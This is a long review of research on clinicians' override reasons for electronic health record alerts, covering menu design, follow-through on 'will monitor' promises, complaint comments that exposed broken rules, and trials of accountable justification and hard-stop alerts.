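Other hospitals offer menus with more clinical content, but these also have faults. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) covers the interaction alerts that ten American healthcare organisations showed in 2016. Clinicians overrode 91% of about 3.1 million alerts and chose a reason from the menu for 71% of the overrides.

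Two of the organisations required a reason. At the other eight, clinicians gave one for 8% to 82% of overrides. Both extremes came from organisations with three-option menus, so a short menu doesn't guarantee an answer. The longest menu had 100 options, and clinicians there gave a reason for 12% of overrides.

The ten menus contained 177 options in total, half of them unrelated to drug interactions, such as "Patient is NOT pregnant" and "Barrett's esophagus", a disorder of the gullet. Many organisations used one list for every kind of medication alert, either because their software allowed only one or because nobody had set up others. Clinicians answered interaction alerts with these unrelated options 84,911 times, about 4% of all the reasons they gave. Wright and colleagues take this as proof that people don't always pick a reason they believe. Careless answers are probably much more common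 than that, because clicking the first option or a random one will often produce a plausible reason.

Of the reasons clinicians entered, 40% were that they would monitor the patient or take precautions, 20% that the alert wasn't clinically significant, and 18% that the benefit outweighed the risk. But one organisation supplied two-thirds of the reasons, because it had by far the most alerts and required an answer to every one. The percentages therefore depend heavily on its menu and staff. Only five of the ten menus had an option about monitoring.

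A comparison of two Saudi hospitals shows that the menu affects which reasons clinicians enter. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that physicians in Medina justified 33.0% of overrides by saying they would monitor the patient, 27.1% by saying they would adjust the dose, and 25.7% by saying the patient had already tolerated the combination. Riyadh's menu offered none of these reasons. The Medina figures cover only interaction alerts, but doctors in Riyadh overrode more than 300,000 of those too, and many must have had similar reasons.

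### Do prescribers keep their promises?

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* also lists "will monitor" among the most common reasons for overriding both allergy and interaction alerts. Unlike "clinical judgement", this reason commits the doctor to an action that a researcher can look for afterwards.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a pharmacist checked whether prescribers in Boston primary care had done what they said they would do when they entered override reasons. Prescribers had chosen "will monitor as recommended" for 218 of the 496 sampled overrides. For the 121 of these that passed the reviewers' first screening, the pharmacist looked for the right test within a set period, such as two weeks for the heart drug digoxin and three weeks for warfarin. Prescribers had ordered the test in 43 cases (35.5%). They had adjusted the dose as promised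 in 21 of 35 cases.

The true rate of monitoring may be higher. The pharmacist counted only tests ordered after the alert, so a doctor who relied on a result from the previous week would be counted as not monitoring. The sample also came from the prescribers who overrode alerts most often, and their colleagues may be more conscientious. Staff physicians, though more senior, did what their reason implied in about 47% of cases, compared with about 75% for the other prescribers.

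Wright and colleagues propose letting prescribers order the blood test or heart trace from the alert itself. At the organisations they studied, choosing "will monitor" recorded an intention but ordered nothing, so the prescriber had to remember to place a separate order. The proposal seems sensible, but the Boston software already let prescribers order follow-up tests when they overrode an alert, and they still left most of the promised monitoring undone. The feature may have increased monitoring, but it was clearly not enough.

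Prescribers were more accurate about the past than about their own future actions. In 63 of the 78 cases where they said the patient had already tolerated the combination, the patient had been taking the newer drug for at least five half-lives, about the time a drug takes to reach a steady level in the body. The abstract's statement that there was no evidence for these claims fits only the other 15 cases.

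Prescribers who entered no explanation often had a reason for the override. In 80 of the 496 overrides, the prescriber picked "other" and typed nothing. The pharmacist found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them, and in 47 the patient had previously received both drugs together. Treating an empty field as a sign of carelessness would therefore often be a mistake.

Doctors made even more promises when they overrode the kidney-disease alert described in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which recommended a blood pressure drug. In 661 of the 742 overrides (89%), the doctor said they would do something later, such as repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Apart from "other", the menu offered only reasons of this kind. The researchers think these were mostly good grounds for delay, and doctors who saw the alert changed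 treatment more often than those who didn't. But the study doesn't report how many of these promises the doctors kept.

Doctors could also close the alert without giving a reason by asking for a reminder at the next visit. In 18 cases, they postponed the same alert more than once. The researchers acknowledge that some doctors may have used the reminder option to avoid giving a reason.

### Who reads the reasons?

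Wright and colleagues identify several purposes for collecting override reasons. Asking for a reason may make the prescriber think again, as the next section discusses. The reason also records that the prescriber knew about the danger, which could matter if the patient later sues. It can save a pharmacist from phoning to ask whether the prescriber meant the order, and it can help the people who maintain the rules improve them. The last two purposes depend on someone receiving the reason and understanding it.

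Often nobody receives the reason a clinician enters. In the United States, override reasons rarely reach outpatient pharmacies. Even within a hospital, a reason addressed to a colleague may never reach them. At four of the ten organisations, the menu had options such as "Defer to pharmacist", "Defer to primary physician" and "Spoke with transplant service", and clinicians chose such an option 52,886 times. The software did not necessarily notify the colleague concerned, so a doctor could believe that the pharmacist was handling the problem when the pharmacist knew nothing about it. Wright and colleagues recommend that the software require the doctor to name the responsible person, who would then have to approve the order.

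Even when pharmacists see the reasons, they can't always use them. Grizzle and colleagues studied overrides at US Veterans Affairs hospitals and rated whether each reason would help a pharmacist checking the order. *Doctors override automated alerts on potential drug interactions*, a US government summary of the study, reports that prescribers gave no reason for 84% of overrides. Half of the reasons they gave for overriding alerts about significant interactions were useful. Some prescribers typed sarcastic remarks. According to the summary, the alerts were partly to blame, because some warned about combinations that don't interact, such as an ointment and a tablet.

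Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015) also describe override reasons as often ambiguous to pharmacists. They tested a new design in a simulation with 20 prescribers, who gave more clinically appropriate reasons when they chose from a preset list than when they typed their own. Because the designers wrote the list, though, a prescriber who paid no attention could still choose a reason that looked appropriate. Pharmacists can understand the listed reasons, but they can't tell from them whether the prescriber thought about the patient.

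Some clinicians don't know what to enter. Elchynski, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Utilizing a Human–Computer Interaction Approach*, watched ten physicians at a Florida hospital respond to practice alerts about patients' genes while thinking aloud. Several were unsure why they were being asked for a comment, and one said, "I am not really sure what comment they want me to enter." They hadn't realised that the comment was optional. Another physician, however, wanted a way to keep an explanation in the patient's record.

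### Reasons that colleagues will see

Clinicians might explain themselves better if they know that others will read what they write. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines what primary care clinicians in Chicago typed in response to alerts in 2019. The alerts came from three pilot studies that aimed to reduce opioid prescribing and, in older patients, risky drug combinations and unnecessary tests. Each alert prompted clinicians who went ahead with the order to type a justification, which other clinicians could read in the visit record. If a clinician left the box empty, the software inserted a sentence saying that no justification was given.

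Clinicians typed a justification about 64% of the time and otherwise left the sentence saying that they had given none. They justified 76% of the opioid alerts, 42% of the drug-combination alerts and 21% of the urine-testing alerts. Many clinicians were evidently willing to let a colleague see that they had given no justification, at least for the testing alerts.

The 560 justifications averaged 29 characters, or a few words. Some gave a diagnosis or symptom, such as "anxiety". Others gave context, for example that the patient had tried other treatments or had taken the drug for years. Others mentioned a conversation with the patient, sometimes with only the word "discussed". Very few seemed to address the patient, although in the study of drug combinations clinicians could include the text in the patient's visit summary.

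Three physicians then rated each justification on a nine-point scale from appropriate to inappropriate. They had to discuss 70% of the justifications before settling on a rating, and they rated 65% as uncertain. They saw the typed text but not the rest of the record, so an uncertain rating means only that the text gave too little information to judge the decision. Still, a colleague who read just the justification would have the same difficulty.

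These entries were far better than the ones in Riyadh, but the audience may not be the main cause, because the two systems differed in many ways. The Chicago clinicians saw a few alerts about specific decisions, and the only consequence of leaving the box empty was one embarrassing sentence. Prescribers in Riyadh had to answer thousands of alerts a day, most of them about duplicate drugs.

### Complaints that led to repairs

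Typed comments have been most useful when clinicians used them to complain. The doctors who saw the kidney-disease alert typed 98 comments, and several identified a fault that the hospital could fix. One doctor wrote "Never met him yet. This field is too early", which was a fair objection to an alert that appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart. Another asked for the removal of an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". Others wrote that the patient had once had a dangerous swelling reaction to the recommended type of drug, didn't have kidney disease, or had a specialist managing their blood pressure. A rule could take each of these facts into account if the record contains it.

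In *Cranky comments* (2018), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues tested whether a hospital could systematically find broken alerts from override comments. The idea came from a student at Partners HealthCare in Boston, who noticed that some of these comments expressed strong frustration. The researchers collected the comments on rule-based alerts, such as reminders to order a test or start a drug, from May 2015 to March 2017. Of the 282 rules that had fired, 120 had at least ten comments each, and those 120 had 36,369 comments in total.

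For each of the 120 rules, a researcher compared up to 50 randomly chosen comments with the patients' records and the rule's logic. A rule counted as broken if it had fired at least once when, by its own logic, it shouldn't have. If it had worked as written but didn't account for an important fact in the record, it counted as improvable. A second researcher checked the conclusions. The researchers classified 62 rules as broken and 13 as improvable, together over a quarter of all the rules in use.

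One broken rule warned that a patient on digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium result. Doctors replied that the result was there and normal. The rule had been misreading records in which the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample. After the hospital corrected the logic, the alert fell from 977 firings a week to 474.

Another rule recommended a beta blocker to patients already taking one, carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol in a separate class that the rule didn't check. The comments on this alert included "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid". A third rule recommended blood tests for patients using the drug cyclosporine only as eye drops, which don't require them. Correcting this rule did not significantly change the number of alerts.

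One wrong alert among 50 was enough to classify a rule as broken, so some of the 62 may have worked nearly all the time. But Aaron and colleagues didn't investigate the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, some of which were probably faulty too, so they regard their count of 75 faulty rules as a minimum.

The researchers also tried to rank the rules automatically, so that a hospital with few staff could start with the worst. Ranking them by how often clinicians commented did not help. Only eight of the top 20 rules were faulty, compared with about 12 in a random selection, presumably because clinicians also comment on sound alerts to explain why a patient is an exception. Searching the comments for words and punctuation marks that suggest annoyance worked much better, with 16 faulty rules in the top 20. A simple statistical classifier trained on comments that the researchers had labelled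 by hand found 17.

The classifier took much more work than the word list and found only one more faulty rule. Partners adopted neither as a substitute for reading the comments, which averaged 25 characters and numbered about 55 a day, or roughly a page of text. The team that maintains the rules now gets a daily email with all the new comments, in which the software highlights the cranky ones. A more capable language model would probably sort the comments better than a word list. But the comments only indicated where to look, and the researchers still had to compare the patient's record with the rule to find the fault.

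Reading comments can also uncover faults that counting alerts misses. A sudden rise in alerts may reveal a rule that has just broken, but a rule that was wrong from the start may fire at a steady rate for years. Partners uses both methods.

Other hospitals may not be able to copy this, because it requires clinicians who type useful comments and software that lets staff retrieve them. Privacy also makes it harder to compare comments between hospitals. Wright and colleagues left typed reasons out of their ten-site study because earlier work had found that they frequently contained confidential patient information, and sometimes passwords.

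## Does having to give a reason change the decision?

Hospitals also ask for reasons because they hope that having to explain an order will make some prescribers reconsider and cancel it. The reasons in the last section don't show whether this happens, because clinicians who cancel an order don't leave one. To find out, researchers have to compare clinicians who are asked for a reason with clinicians who aren't. Several randomised trials have done so, and their results disagree.

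### An answer about warfarin

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, studied orders that combined warfarin with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, almost the same as the naproxen prescription in the first section. They randomised 1,963 clinicians who used a hospital's ordering software between August 2006 and December 2007. One group saw the commercial software's passive alert. The other saw a customised alert that required a response, which the researchers expected to work better because clinicians rarely reacted to ordinary alerts.

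Strom and colleagues counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug that had set off the alert. That happened after 114 of 464 customised alerts (25%) and 154 of 560 passive ones (28%). After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). They conclude that demanding a response had no effect beyond the passive alert's.

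The interval is wide, however. Applied to the passive group's 28%, it ranges from desirable responses after roughly 15% of alerts to desirable responses after roughly 35%. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but an improvement of about seven points is still possible.

Clinicians are very unlikely to have grown tired of this particular alert, because its two versions together fired only 1,024 times in more than 16 months, about once for every two clinicians. Some may have dismissed it out of habit from dismissing other alerts, but the trial did not examine this.

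### A sentence in the patient's record

Colds, flu and most cases of bronchitis come from viruses, which antibiotics don't treat, but American doctors still often prescribe antibiotics for them. Courses and feedback had typically reduced this prescribing by only about 10%. In *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013) suspected that many doctors already knew the guideline and needed a motive to follow it. Their protocol describes an "accountable justification" meant to give doctors that motive.

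The alert appeared when a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a patient with one of these diagnoses. It summarised the guideline in a sentence or two. A clinician who still wanted the antibiotic had to tick a box and type a reason in their own words. The alert included a notice that the reason would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it, and that leaving it blank would add the sentence "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If the clinician cancelled the order, the request for a reason disappeared and nothing went into the record. The alert did not appear for patients with certain long-term illnesses that could justify an antibiotic.

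The researchers had several reasons to expect the alert to work. It stated a professional norm, and the typed reason let colleagues see and judge any departure from that norm. The alert also changed the default. Prescribing and not prescribing had required about the same paperwork, but now only prescribing required an explanation. A clinician might avoid the antibiotic to save effort, or because the default looked like a recommendation. These mechanisms all operate at once, so a trial of the whole alert can't distinguish between them.

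*Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested requiring a reason for 18 months with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The trial also tested two other interventions, called suggested alternatives and peer comparison. Suggested alternatives gave clinicians a list of treatments other than antibiotics. Peer comparison was a regular email that told clinicians whether they were among the 10% with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. Those who weren't received the subject line "You are not a top performer."

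The researchers used a factorial design, randomising whole practices to one of eight combinations of the three interventions, from none to all three. About half the practices therefore used accountable justification, spread across all the combinations of the other two interventions. This design lets researchers estimate each intervention's effect from the whole sample, provided the interventions don't greatly strengthen or weaken one another. Meeker and colleagues found no significant sign that they did.

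Inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of relevant visits in practices with accountable justification, and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. The difference-in-differences estimate is an additional reduction of 7.0 percentage points with accountable justification (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

About three-fifths of the fall in prescribing at the justification practices would thus have happened without any prompt. All the clinicians, including the controls, had volunteered, taken a short course on the guidelines and agreed to let researchers examine their prescribing. Each practice received about $1,200 per full-time clinician for taking part. Any of these could have made the control clinicians more careful, and prescribing may have been falling anyway.

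Seven points is still a large effect for an alert. By the end, clinicians in the justification practices were prescribing these antibiotics at well under half the control rate. The estimated reduction was 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) for peer comparison and 5.0 points for suggested alternatives, but the interval for suggested alternatives ran from a reduction of 7.8 points to an increase of 0.1.

A smaller pilot for this trial had found no effect of the justification, with an odds ratio of 0.98 and an interval from 0.42 to 2.29. In *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, Persell, Doctor and colleagues (2016) randomised 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic to the same eight combinations, which left three clinicians with the justification alone. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% of visits across all the groups.

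This is weak evidence against the alert. The 28 clinicians together wrote only 46 of the antibiotic prescriptions in question during the trial year, too few to distinguish a halving from a doubling. They also worked alongside one another, so those without the alert could hear about it from those who had it. The researchers suspect that this contamination contributed to the result, along with the effect of being watched and the already low rate of prescribing. Randomising by practice, as the larger trial did, reduces contamination but not the effect of being watched.

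### Adding the reason to an alert that everyone sees

The larger antibiotic trial couldn't isolate the effect of the typed reason, because control practices had no such alert. The short statement of the guideline might have caused most of the change in prescribing. *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians* (Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues, 2022) came closer to separating the two in an opioid trial. The trial included 22,616 patients with new muscle, joint or back pain or headache who had received no opioid in the previous year. Their 525 clinicians worked at 48 practices in Pennsylvania and Utah.

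In every group, a clinician who entered an opioid saw an alert with a checklist of safe prescribing recommendations and a link to order other treatments. At half the practices, the alert also required a typed justification, with a notice that it would be visible in the record. Half the practices were due to receive monthly emails comparing each clinician's opioid prescribing with that of colleagues, and a practice could have either addition, both or neither.

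Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients at practices with neither addition, 3.6% with the justification prompt, 2.6% with the emails and 1.9% with both. After adjusting for differences between practices, the odds ratio for a prescription where the software prompted for a reason was 0.74, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.18, which is compatible with both a halving of the odds and a modest increase. The unadjusted odds were 21% lower, a gap that chance would rarely produce if patients were independent. However, patients at the same practice tend to receive similar treatment, and prescribing rates ranged from zero at some practices to 9.5% at others.

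The trial was too small to answer the question because opioid prescribing was much rarer than expected. Kraemer and colleagues had planned for about 20% of patients to receive an opioid, but the average was 3.1%. They also couldn't extract accurate data on each practice's earlier prescribing, which they had hoped to adjust for.

The email result shows how much the missing data matter. Practices assigned to the emails had significantly lower odds of prescribing over the whole trial (odds ratio 0.60, 0.38 to 0.96). However, the odds ratio was already 0.60 before the first emails went out in May 2019, eight months into the trial, and it was 0.59 afterwards. The emails can't have caused that earlier gap, so the practices in that group probably prescribed fewer opioids from the start. A similar imbalance could have raised or lowered the estimate for the justification.

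The alert itself stopped few orders. Clinicians continued with the opioid in 394 of the 447 cases (88.1%) where the software showed the guideline, and they opened the link to other treatments 13 times. The alert may also have missed many prescriptions. In all, 703 patients received an opioid, and for about 300 of them the software either didn't show the alert or didn't record it.

One feature of the antibiotic alert was absent because the groups that governed the health systems' software asked the researchers not to insert a sentence in the record when a clinician left the justification empty. Clinicians could therefore ignore the request for a justification without leaving a mark in the record.

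### Unnecessary tests in older patients

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial that combined the most features. It ran at 60 primary care practices in one Chicago-area health system from September 2020 to February 2022. All 371 clinicians were offered a brief online course on three kinds of overuse. At half the practices, the software also interrupted clinicians when they placed a relevant order.

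One alert covered the PSA blood test for prostate cancer in men aged 76 or over, another covered urine tests for women aged 65 or over with no specific symptom on record, and the third covered drugs that push blood sugar too low in patients aged 75 or over with diabetes. All three described the possible harms and good practice. The PSA alert added that most of the health system's primary care clinicians rarely or never ordered the test in men over 75. The PSA and urine alerts also prompted clinicians who went ahead to enter an accountable justification, and the software noted in the chart if they gave none. The diabetes alert did not prompt for a reason.

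| Target | Reason requested | Rate with alerts, before and after | Rate with the course only, before and after | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests | yes | 32.0 to 28.5 | 28.2 to 32.4 | −8.7 (−10.2 to −7.1) |
| Urine tests without a recorded reason | yes | 33.7 to 24.2 | 27.3 to 24.9 | −5.5 (−7.0 to −3.6) |
| Diabetes overtreatment | no | 20.0 to 16.7 | 15.9 to 15.9 | −1.4 (−2.8 to −0.03) |

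The rates are per 100 eligible patients per year. The two alerts that requested a reason had much larger effects than the one that didn't, but the researchers didn't randomise which alerts would request one. Declining to order a test is also a smaller step than changing the treatment of a patient who seems to be doing well.

The PSA result comes almost entirely from the practices without alerts. After adjustment, testing rose by 8.2 points there and fell by only 0.4 at the practices with alerts, so the alerts seem to have prevented an increase. An error in the randomisation had also left the groups unequal at the start, with average PSA rates of 30.9 at the alert practices and 18.7 at the others. Unusually high or low rates tend to drift back towards the average, which would narrow the gap, but drift alone would not make the groups' overall rates cross over, as they did.

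The urine result is harder to interpret because the researchers counted a woman as overtested if she had a urine test but no diagnostic code that could explain it. A clinician could therefore lower the measured rate by ordering fewer tests or by entering a symptom for the same tests. Persell and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation explains at least part of the fall.

Testing seems to have fallen as well. Urinalysis among all women aged 65 or over fell by 1.0 per 100 patients more at the practices with alerts than at the others (0.2 to 2.0). The number of women tested each year fell by 28% at the practices with alerts, from 5,893 to 4,264, and by 12% at the others, though changes in how many patients each practice saw could explain some of that gap.

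The researchers found no increase in emergency care for urinary infections. Among diabetes patients whose blood sugar had been tightly controlled, an extra 0.47 per 100 (0.04 to 1.20) later had poor control at the practices with alerts. The trial was far too short to detect any harm from missed prostate cancers.

Persell and colleagues say they can't tell whether the wording and the request for a reason mattered, or whether any alert would have worked as well. They cite two other studies of alerts meant to reduce PSA testing. Ho and colleagues ran a randomised trial of alerts that stated the recommendations but didn't mention harms, compare clinicians with their colleagues or ask for a reason. Those alerts did not significantly reduce overuse. At the Veterans Affairs health system in Los Angeles, a simple recommendation did reduce PSA testing, but that study wasn't randomised.

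Trials of opioid prescribing have run into the same difficulty. The protocol for *Application of Economics & Social psychology to improve Opioid Prescribing Safety (AESOPS)* describes a cluster randomised trial of prompts that encourage clinicians to follow guidelines on opioids for noncancer pain. In the first AESOPS trial, clinics in Illinois and California receive either guideline education alone or education plus a package that includes an accountable justification, a commitment made in advance to address risky prescriptions, and a tool that broadens conversations about pain. Comparing these two groups can't show how much of any effect comes from the justification.

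### After the prompt is switched off

If writing a reason taught clinicians something or changed their habits, its effect should outlast the prompt. *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care* (Linder, Meeker and colleagues, 2017) followed up the antibiotic trial 12 months after the interventions ended. USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work* reports that inappropriate prescribing had risen from 6.1% to 10.2% at practices that had used accountable justification, and from 4.8% to 6.3% at practices that had received the peer comparison emails. At the control practices, it had fallen from about 14% to about 12%.

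The gap between the justification practices and the controls shrank from about eight points to two. About two-thirds of that change came from increased prescribing in the justification practices after the prompt disappeared, and the rest from continued improvement among the controls. The gap for the peer comparison practices shrank from about nine points to six. One speculative explanation is that clinicians who have been ranked against their colleagues may keep thinking of themselves as good or poor performers, whereas they have to give a reason only when the software requires one. The figures suggest that most of the justification's effect depended on the alert.

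HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports mixed results from the trial in older patients 12 months after its alerts stopped. The reduction in PSA testing had not lasted, but the reduction in urine tests ordered without a recorded reason had. Clinicians may have learned to order fewer urine tests. They may also have kept entering a symptom with the order, which takes a few seconds and would be enough to preserve the measured improvement.

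The effect of feedback that doesn't ask for a reason can fade too. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* followed 29 practices that had received an educational session and peer comparison. The share of respiratory visits that ended in an antibiotic prescription had fallen from 35.2% to 23.0%. In the 14 months after the feedback stopped, it was 28.9%, so about half the reduction had been lost. The study had no randomised control group.

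Linder and colleagues suggest that clinics might keep the interventions permanently, given their low cost. Keeping the justification requirement would mean keeping one more alert that interrupts clinicians. Neither the antibiotic trial nor the one in older patients ran longer than 18 months.

### What could explain the disagreement

| Trial | Order in question | What the comparison group saw | What the researchers counted | Estimated effect |
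|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | anti-inflammatory painkiller with warfarin | a passive alert | orders that went ahead after an alert | odds ratio 1.22 (0.69 to 2.16) |
| Kraemer and colleagues | opioid for new pain | the same alert without the request | patients prescribed an opioid | odds ratio 0.74 (0.46 to 1.18) |
| Meeker and colleagues | antibiotic for a viral infection | no justification alert | visits that ended in an antibiotic | 7.0 points lower |
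| Persell and colleagues | PSA and urine tests | no alert | patients tested, or tested without a recorded reason | 8.7 and 5.5 points lower |

Two trials found clear effects when they compared a request for a reason with no alert. The two that compared it with another alert found no clear effects. The simplest explanation is that the alert changes some decisions and the request adds little. The result from Ho and colleagues counts against this, since their alerts included no request for a reason and did not significantly reduce overuse. But this argument relies on comparing trials in different health systems, where researchers wrote their alerts differently in several ways.

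The two trials in the table without a clear effect both concerned painkillers, another pattern that nobody has tested. A patient in pain expects some treatment, so a doctor who gives up the first drug has to find another. A doctor can often skip a routine PSA test or an antibiotic for a cold without replacing it. The effect was also smaller for diabetes overtreatment, where following the advice means changing an existing treatment, than for the two tests. If this explains the pattern, asking for a reason works best when the clinician can easily avoid giving one. Four trials are too few to establish that, especially since the painkiller trials also had stricter comparison groups.

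Offering an alternative might make it easier to give up the order. Meeker and colleagues tested this separately, and their estimated effect of five points narrowly missed statistical significance. In the pilot, suggested alternatives reduced antibiotics for respiratory diagnoses outside the main target, with an odds ratio of 0.62 (0.44 to 0.89), but not significantly for the colds and bronchitis they were meant to address. The opioid trial offered alternatives in every group, and clinicians almost never opened them, so it can't show what difference they made.

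No trial in this report compared a reason that colleagues can see with the same reason kept private. The researchers who designed the antibiotic alert expected visibility to matter because people care about their reputations, and it may. But the opioid trial also made reasons visible, and its result was inconclusive. That could be because its software didn't add a sentence showing that the reason box was left empty, though researchers haven't tested that sentence on its own either. In the Chicago pilot studies from the last section, clinicians often left the box empty even though the software would add such a sentence.

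The evidence on stating a clear norm is no better. Every alert that worked told the clinician what good practice was. The antibiotic alert also had the advantage of a guideline with few exceptions, many of which the software screened out. Combining warfarin with a painkiller is more debatable, since a doctor may plan a short course and extra blood tests. But the opioid alert also listed recommendations, and the Ho alerts consisted of little else. A norm alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and nobody has randomised clinicians to the same request for a reason with and without a stated norm.

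Prompt frequency doesn't distinguish the successful trials from the others. The warfarin alert fired about once for every two clinicians, and the opioid trial recorded fewer alerts than it had clinicians. Clinicians in the antibiotic trial averaged 68 relevant visits each over 18 months. If they had ordered an antibiotic at one visit in five, each would have seen the alert about 14 times, or less than once a month. All these prompts were far rarer than the thousands a day in Riyadh. None of these trials varied the frequency, so it's an open question whether requiring a justification would still have an effect if clinicians had to give one several times a day.

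The way Strom and colleagues counted could also have hidden an effect. They measured what clinicians did after an alert, so their percentages leave out doctors who remembered the alert and never started the order. The other trials counted visits or patients, which includes such doctors. If the two warfarin groups were about the same size, the clinicians who had to respond went ahead with the combination 14% less often than the others (350 times against 406), a reduction that the comparison of 25% with 28% leaves out. Chance could easily produce that difference, particularly if a few clinicians accounted for many of the alerts.

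## What happens when an alert cannot simply be dismissed?

Clinicians could get past every alert in the last section on their own. In the warfarin and painkiller trial, Strom and colleagues required a response but did not block the order, and prescribing barely changed. During the same period, they ran a second trial at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals with an alert that stopped the order.

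### Warfarin and an antibiotic in Philadelphia

The second trial, published in the *Archives of Internal Medicine* in 2010, concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this interaction one of the very few known to matter. Pharmacists at the hospitals already phoned any clinician who prescribed the two drugs together, but some clinicians kept doing so.

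*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the trial randomised 1,971 clinicians, almost all resident physicians, either to continue with the pharmacists' calls or to see a near-hard stop, a pop-up that refused the order. The pop-up stated that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could still get the order through by phoning the pharmacy for an exception or by entering in the software that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They used the second route only seven times.

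A response counted as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians in the blocked group responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%). In the other group, they did so in 20 of the 148 cases (13.5%) where the alert would have fired. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 0.12 times as high with the block (95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33).

The number of reorders fell by much less than those percentages suggest. The two groups were almost equal in size, and clinicians reordered the drug 83 times in the blocked group and 128 times in the other, a reduction of 35%. The blocked group had more alerts, perhaps by chance, or perhaps because some clinicians tried again later and set off another.

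The ten-minute limit may also have favoured the block. If a pharmacist phoned after half an hour and persuaded the doctor to cancel, the cancellation would not have counted. On the other hand, some reorders in the blocked group may have been safe. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, 78 of the 83 were for warfarin, and the pop-up's instructions for clinicians who wanted warfarin were to stop the antibiotic first, after which the software would process the order. A clinician who did that within ten minutes seems to have counted as a failure.

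The block was most effective in its first three months. Its effect then declined steadily, though the two groups still differed at the end. The alert fired only 194 times among 985 clinicians in six months, so overload is unlikely to explain the decline. Clinicians may have learned how to get around the block.

### Four delayed treatments

The university's ethics board had at first doubted whether the trial was ethical, because it was sure the block would work and worried about the patients in the other group. It approved the study on condition that the researchers check for harm every month. In those checks, the researchers found four patients in the blocked group whose treatment had suffered. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment when they should have. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin.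 The board ended the trial in February 2007, about three weeks before its planned finish.

Accounts differ on whether the four came to harm. Penn Medicine said in a press release that none did, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the alert "actually hurt people". Strom and Schinnar report that the patients' records contained no infection or clotting event that the delays could have caused. The board objected to the risk to these patients, and four is a lot out of the 52 the alert had involved.

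The trial cannot show whether the block did more harm than good. The researchers looked for delays caused by the alert, so they had no comparable count for the other group, where a pharmacist's call might also have delayed treatment. They also did not count the bleeds the block prevented. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that this would require reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs.

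The wording of the pop-up may have contributed to the two warfarin delays. Clinicians ordering the antibiotic saw an invitation to phone the pharmacy if their patient urgently needed it, but those ordering warfarin saw only an instruction to stop the antibiotic. A doctor whose patient needed both drugs could reasonably have concluded that warfarin was not allowed.

The hospitals went back to relying on pharmacists' calls. About 300 of their patients a year still received both drugs, which is sometimes the right treatment, for example for patients with HIV.

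### Duplicate blood tests in Cleveland

Blocking a repeated blood test carries much less risk than blocking a drug. At the Cleveland Clinic in Ohio, doctors often ordered a test that a colleague had already ordered that day, because checking took too many clicks. The clinic first tried a pop-up that doctors could dismiss, and they ignored it. In 2011 it began blocking the duplicate order and displaying the earlier result instead. *Shutting down orders for duplicate tests* (Today's Hospitalist, 2014) reports that the medical staff approved the first dozen tests to be blocked and insisted on a way round the block, which was to phone the laboratory and explain. The list grew to nearly 1,300 tests, and doctors asked for only a handful to be removed.

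Procop, Keating and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing duplicate testing*, compared this hard stop with a soft stop that doctors could bypass without giving a reason. The hard stop was effective 92.3% of the time and the soft stop 42.6%. But the comparison was not randomised. The clinic used the hard stop on its main campus and the soft stop at its regional hospitals, where half the practitioners were in private practice and many still wrote orders for a clerk to enter.

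The tests probably differed as well, since the hard stop saved about $17 for each test avoided and the soft stop about $8 ($16.08 and $3.52 per alert). Still, these differences are unlikely to explain the whole 50-point gap, because doctors on the main campus had also ignored the first version of the alert, which they could dismiss.

The gap has since widened. Cleveland Clinic's *Laboratory Stewardship* reports that the soft stop was about 15% effective in 2024 and that doctors dismiss a growing share of these alerts. The hard stop fired 14,952 times that year, and doctors obtained a code to override it 107 times (0.7%). The clinic counts the other 14,845 alerts as unnecessary tests prevented.

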